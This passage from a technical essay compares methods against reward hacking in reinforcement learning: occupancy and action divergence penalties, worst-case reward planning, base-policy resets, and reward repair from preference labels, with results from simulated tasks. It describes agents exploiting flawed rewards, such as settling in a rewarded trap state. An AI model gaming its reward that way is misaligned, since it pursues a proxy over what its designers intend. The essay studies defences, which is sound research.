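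The traffic results fit the pattern less well. The action penalty does nearly as well as the best alternative. The state-only chi-squared penalty hardly improves on the base policy, and the state-only KL penalty has a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds, so at least one run must have failed badly. One likely reason is that the state-only guarantee holds only when the reward doesn't depend on actions, and Liu and colleagues describe the traffic rewards as including acceleration. In the pandemic simulator, the state-action chi-squared penalty closes only 11% of the gap, and the best penalty closes 21%.

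All these figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because each method uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can choose the weight this way when the true reward is unknown.

### One reply or many turns

The last column of the table has no separate occupancy results, because for a chatbot that answers single prompts the two kinds of penalty are the same. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. The model has no influence over which prompts arrive, so the visit ratio for a prompt and reply is

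$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} = \frac{\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu_0(s)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of prompts. Counting each word fragment as a separate action doesn't separate them either, at least for the KL divergence. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of actions produces a given text. The probability of reaching a state is the product of the action probabilities along the way, so a sum of action penalties already contains the difference in visits.

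Laidlaw and colleagues expect a penalty on changes in actions to differ from a penalty on changes in visited states for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Their proof that the two penalties are equivalent assumes a deterministic environment in which each state has a single history. Random replies from a tool need not break the equivalence if the state is the full transcript, because the replies have the same probabilities under both policies, so these probabilities cancel. The equivalence breaks if the state describes the outside world, such as the files on a computer, because many sequences of commands can produce the same files. Two agents could then differ only slightly in each command and still leave the computer in very different states.

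### When the penalty blocks a better route

A visit ratio measures how unusual a state is, so it cannot distinguish good new states from bad ones. If a better policy has to do something the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, whatever the correlation, the bound can fail to rise above zero even when a better policy uses only states and actions that the base policy already uses. Maximising the bound therefore protects against doing worse than the base policy, but it does not guarantee doing better.

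In the corridor, no penalty weight $\lambda$ gives the direct route a higher penalised score than both the slow base policy and staying in cell 4. The direct route's learned return is only 0.011 higher than the base policy's, so it outscores the base policy only if $\lambda$ is below 0.065. It outscores staying in cell 4 only if $\lambda$ is above 0.56.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* ran the same test on its safe, hacking and true-reward policies, with ten seeds in each of four grid worlds. In a task with rocks, diamonds and a switch that makes the reward for pushing rocks ten times that for diamonds, no such weight existed for any seed. Such a weight existed for at most 30% of seeds in a tomato-watering task and at most 60% in a box-moving task, depending on the divergence and on how the policies randomised their actions. In the fourth task,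 one existed for 40% to 100% of seeds.

This test only ranks three finished policies. Training with the penalty might find a fourth that is better than the safe one, though not the best. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own tomato task, which differs in its details, penalised training raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. The objection is therefore stronger when the penalty is meant to reach the best policy from a poor base than when it is meant to improve on a decent one. Consistent with this, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the base policy is nearly optimal, a policy with a non-negative bound is nearly optimal too.

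The grid-world paper proposes an alternative that needs no fixed base policy. Before the agent learns from a surprising new experience, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without, and scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience. In all seven tasks, the resulting agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it cannot reject an error that the agent's estimates already contain. The paper gives the boat that circles for points as an example. The corridor agent would have the same problem, because its reward model already values cell 4.

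Another option is to move the base policy along with the agent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically reset the reference to the current language model. In theory, $k$ stages with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ end at the same policy as one stage with weight $\beta/k$, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(\hat R/\beta)$. In the experiment, the learned reward ended up in roughly the same range, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes. Resets are risky if the agent has started to settle in a trap, because the trap then becomes part of the new reference.

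Liu and colleagues keep the base policy fixed and plan for the worst reward that is consistent with the correlation. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the learned one over the base policy's visits, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. With both rewards standardised, the worst-case return is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{base}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat R]^2}$$

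This is the exact worst case, so it is never looser than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. It also suggests a way to choose $r$ without the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained with several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case return. Their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the original penalty, which is unsurprising because they trained for worst-case return. Their policies also remained competitive on true reward.

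However, an agent that plans for the worst reward still avoids new routes, because the reward in a state that the base policy never visits can be arbitrarily bad. In the corridor, this formula also ranks the slow base policy above the direct route. A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. In principle this helps, because weights that fit familiar states also limit the reward in new ones, but the advantage shrank when the policies were evaluated with features that had been missing in training.

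### New labels on the states the agent visits

A person who looks at a new state can say whether it is good, which no visit ratio can. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this to correct a reward written by a designer. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, pairs the policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, and asks which run in each pair is better. It then fits a correction $g$, which it adds to the original reward:

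$$\text{loss}(g) = L_{\text{pref}}(\hat R + g) + \lambda_1 \cdot \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \cdot \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for preferences, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The second term discourages changes to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The third discourages changes to the better run in pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly, so lowering the worse run's reward is the easier way to reduce the loss. Both weights shrink over the rounds, in case the original reward was too low somewhere instead of too high.

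In the corridor, a person comparing a run stuck in cell 4 with a slow run that finishes would prefer the slow run. The learned reward ranks them the other way round, so the correction lowers the reward of the stuck run. Because $g$ depends on the whole transition, it can penalise waiting in cell 4 without penalising passing through it. The reference run only has to provide a contrast, and no penalty stops the agent from doing much better than it.

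The paper compared this method with occupancy-penalised training on the same four control tasks, using the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergences for the penalty. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the penalty did, and beat the reference policy in every task. Except in traffic, the method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, although with only three seeds. Even with a randomly initialised reference policy, it matched or beat the others. Adding the occupancy penalty to a method that learns a correction from new labels did not bring that method level with reward repair, except in traffic when it also used the new loss.

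The comparison is slightly uneven because the penalty used no labels. The labels were also simulated from the true reward over complete runs, whereas a real doctor would have to compare pairs of glucose records, each 5,760 steps long. Human labellers who like to see progress may also approve of a trap, as the labellers of Atari clips apparently did.

New labels also come only after the agent has visited the bad states. This is harmless in a simulator, but an insulin pump could harm a patient before anyone labels the run, so a penalty that keeps the agent near familiar glucose levels is the safer first step there. The repair also does not always last. With longer training, the true reward eventually fell in the glucose task, though not in the traffic and pandemic tasks.
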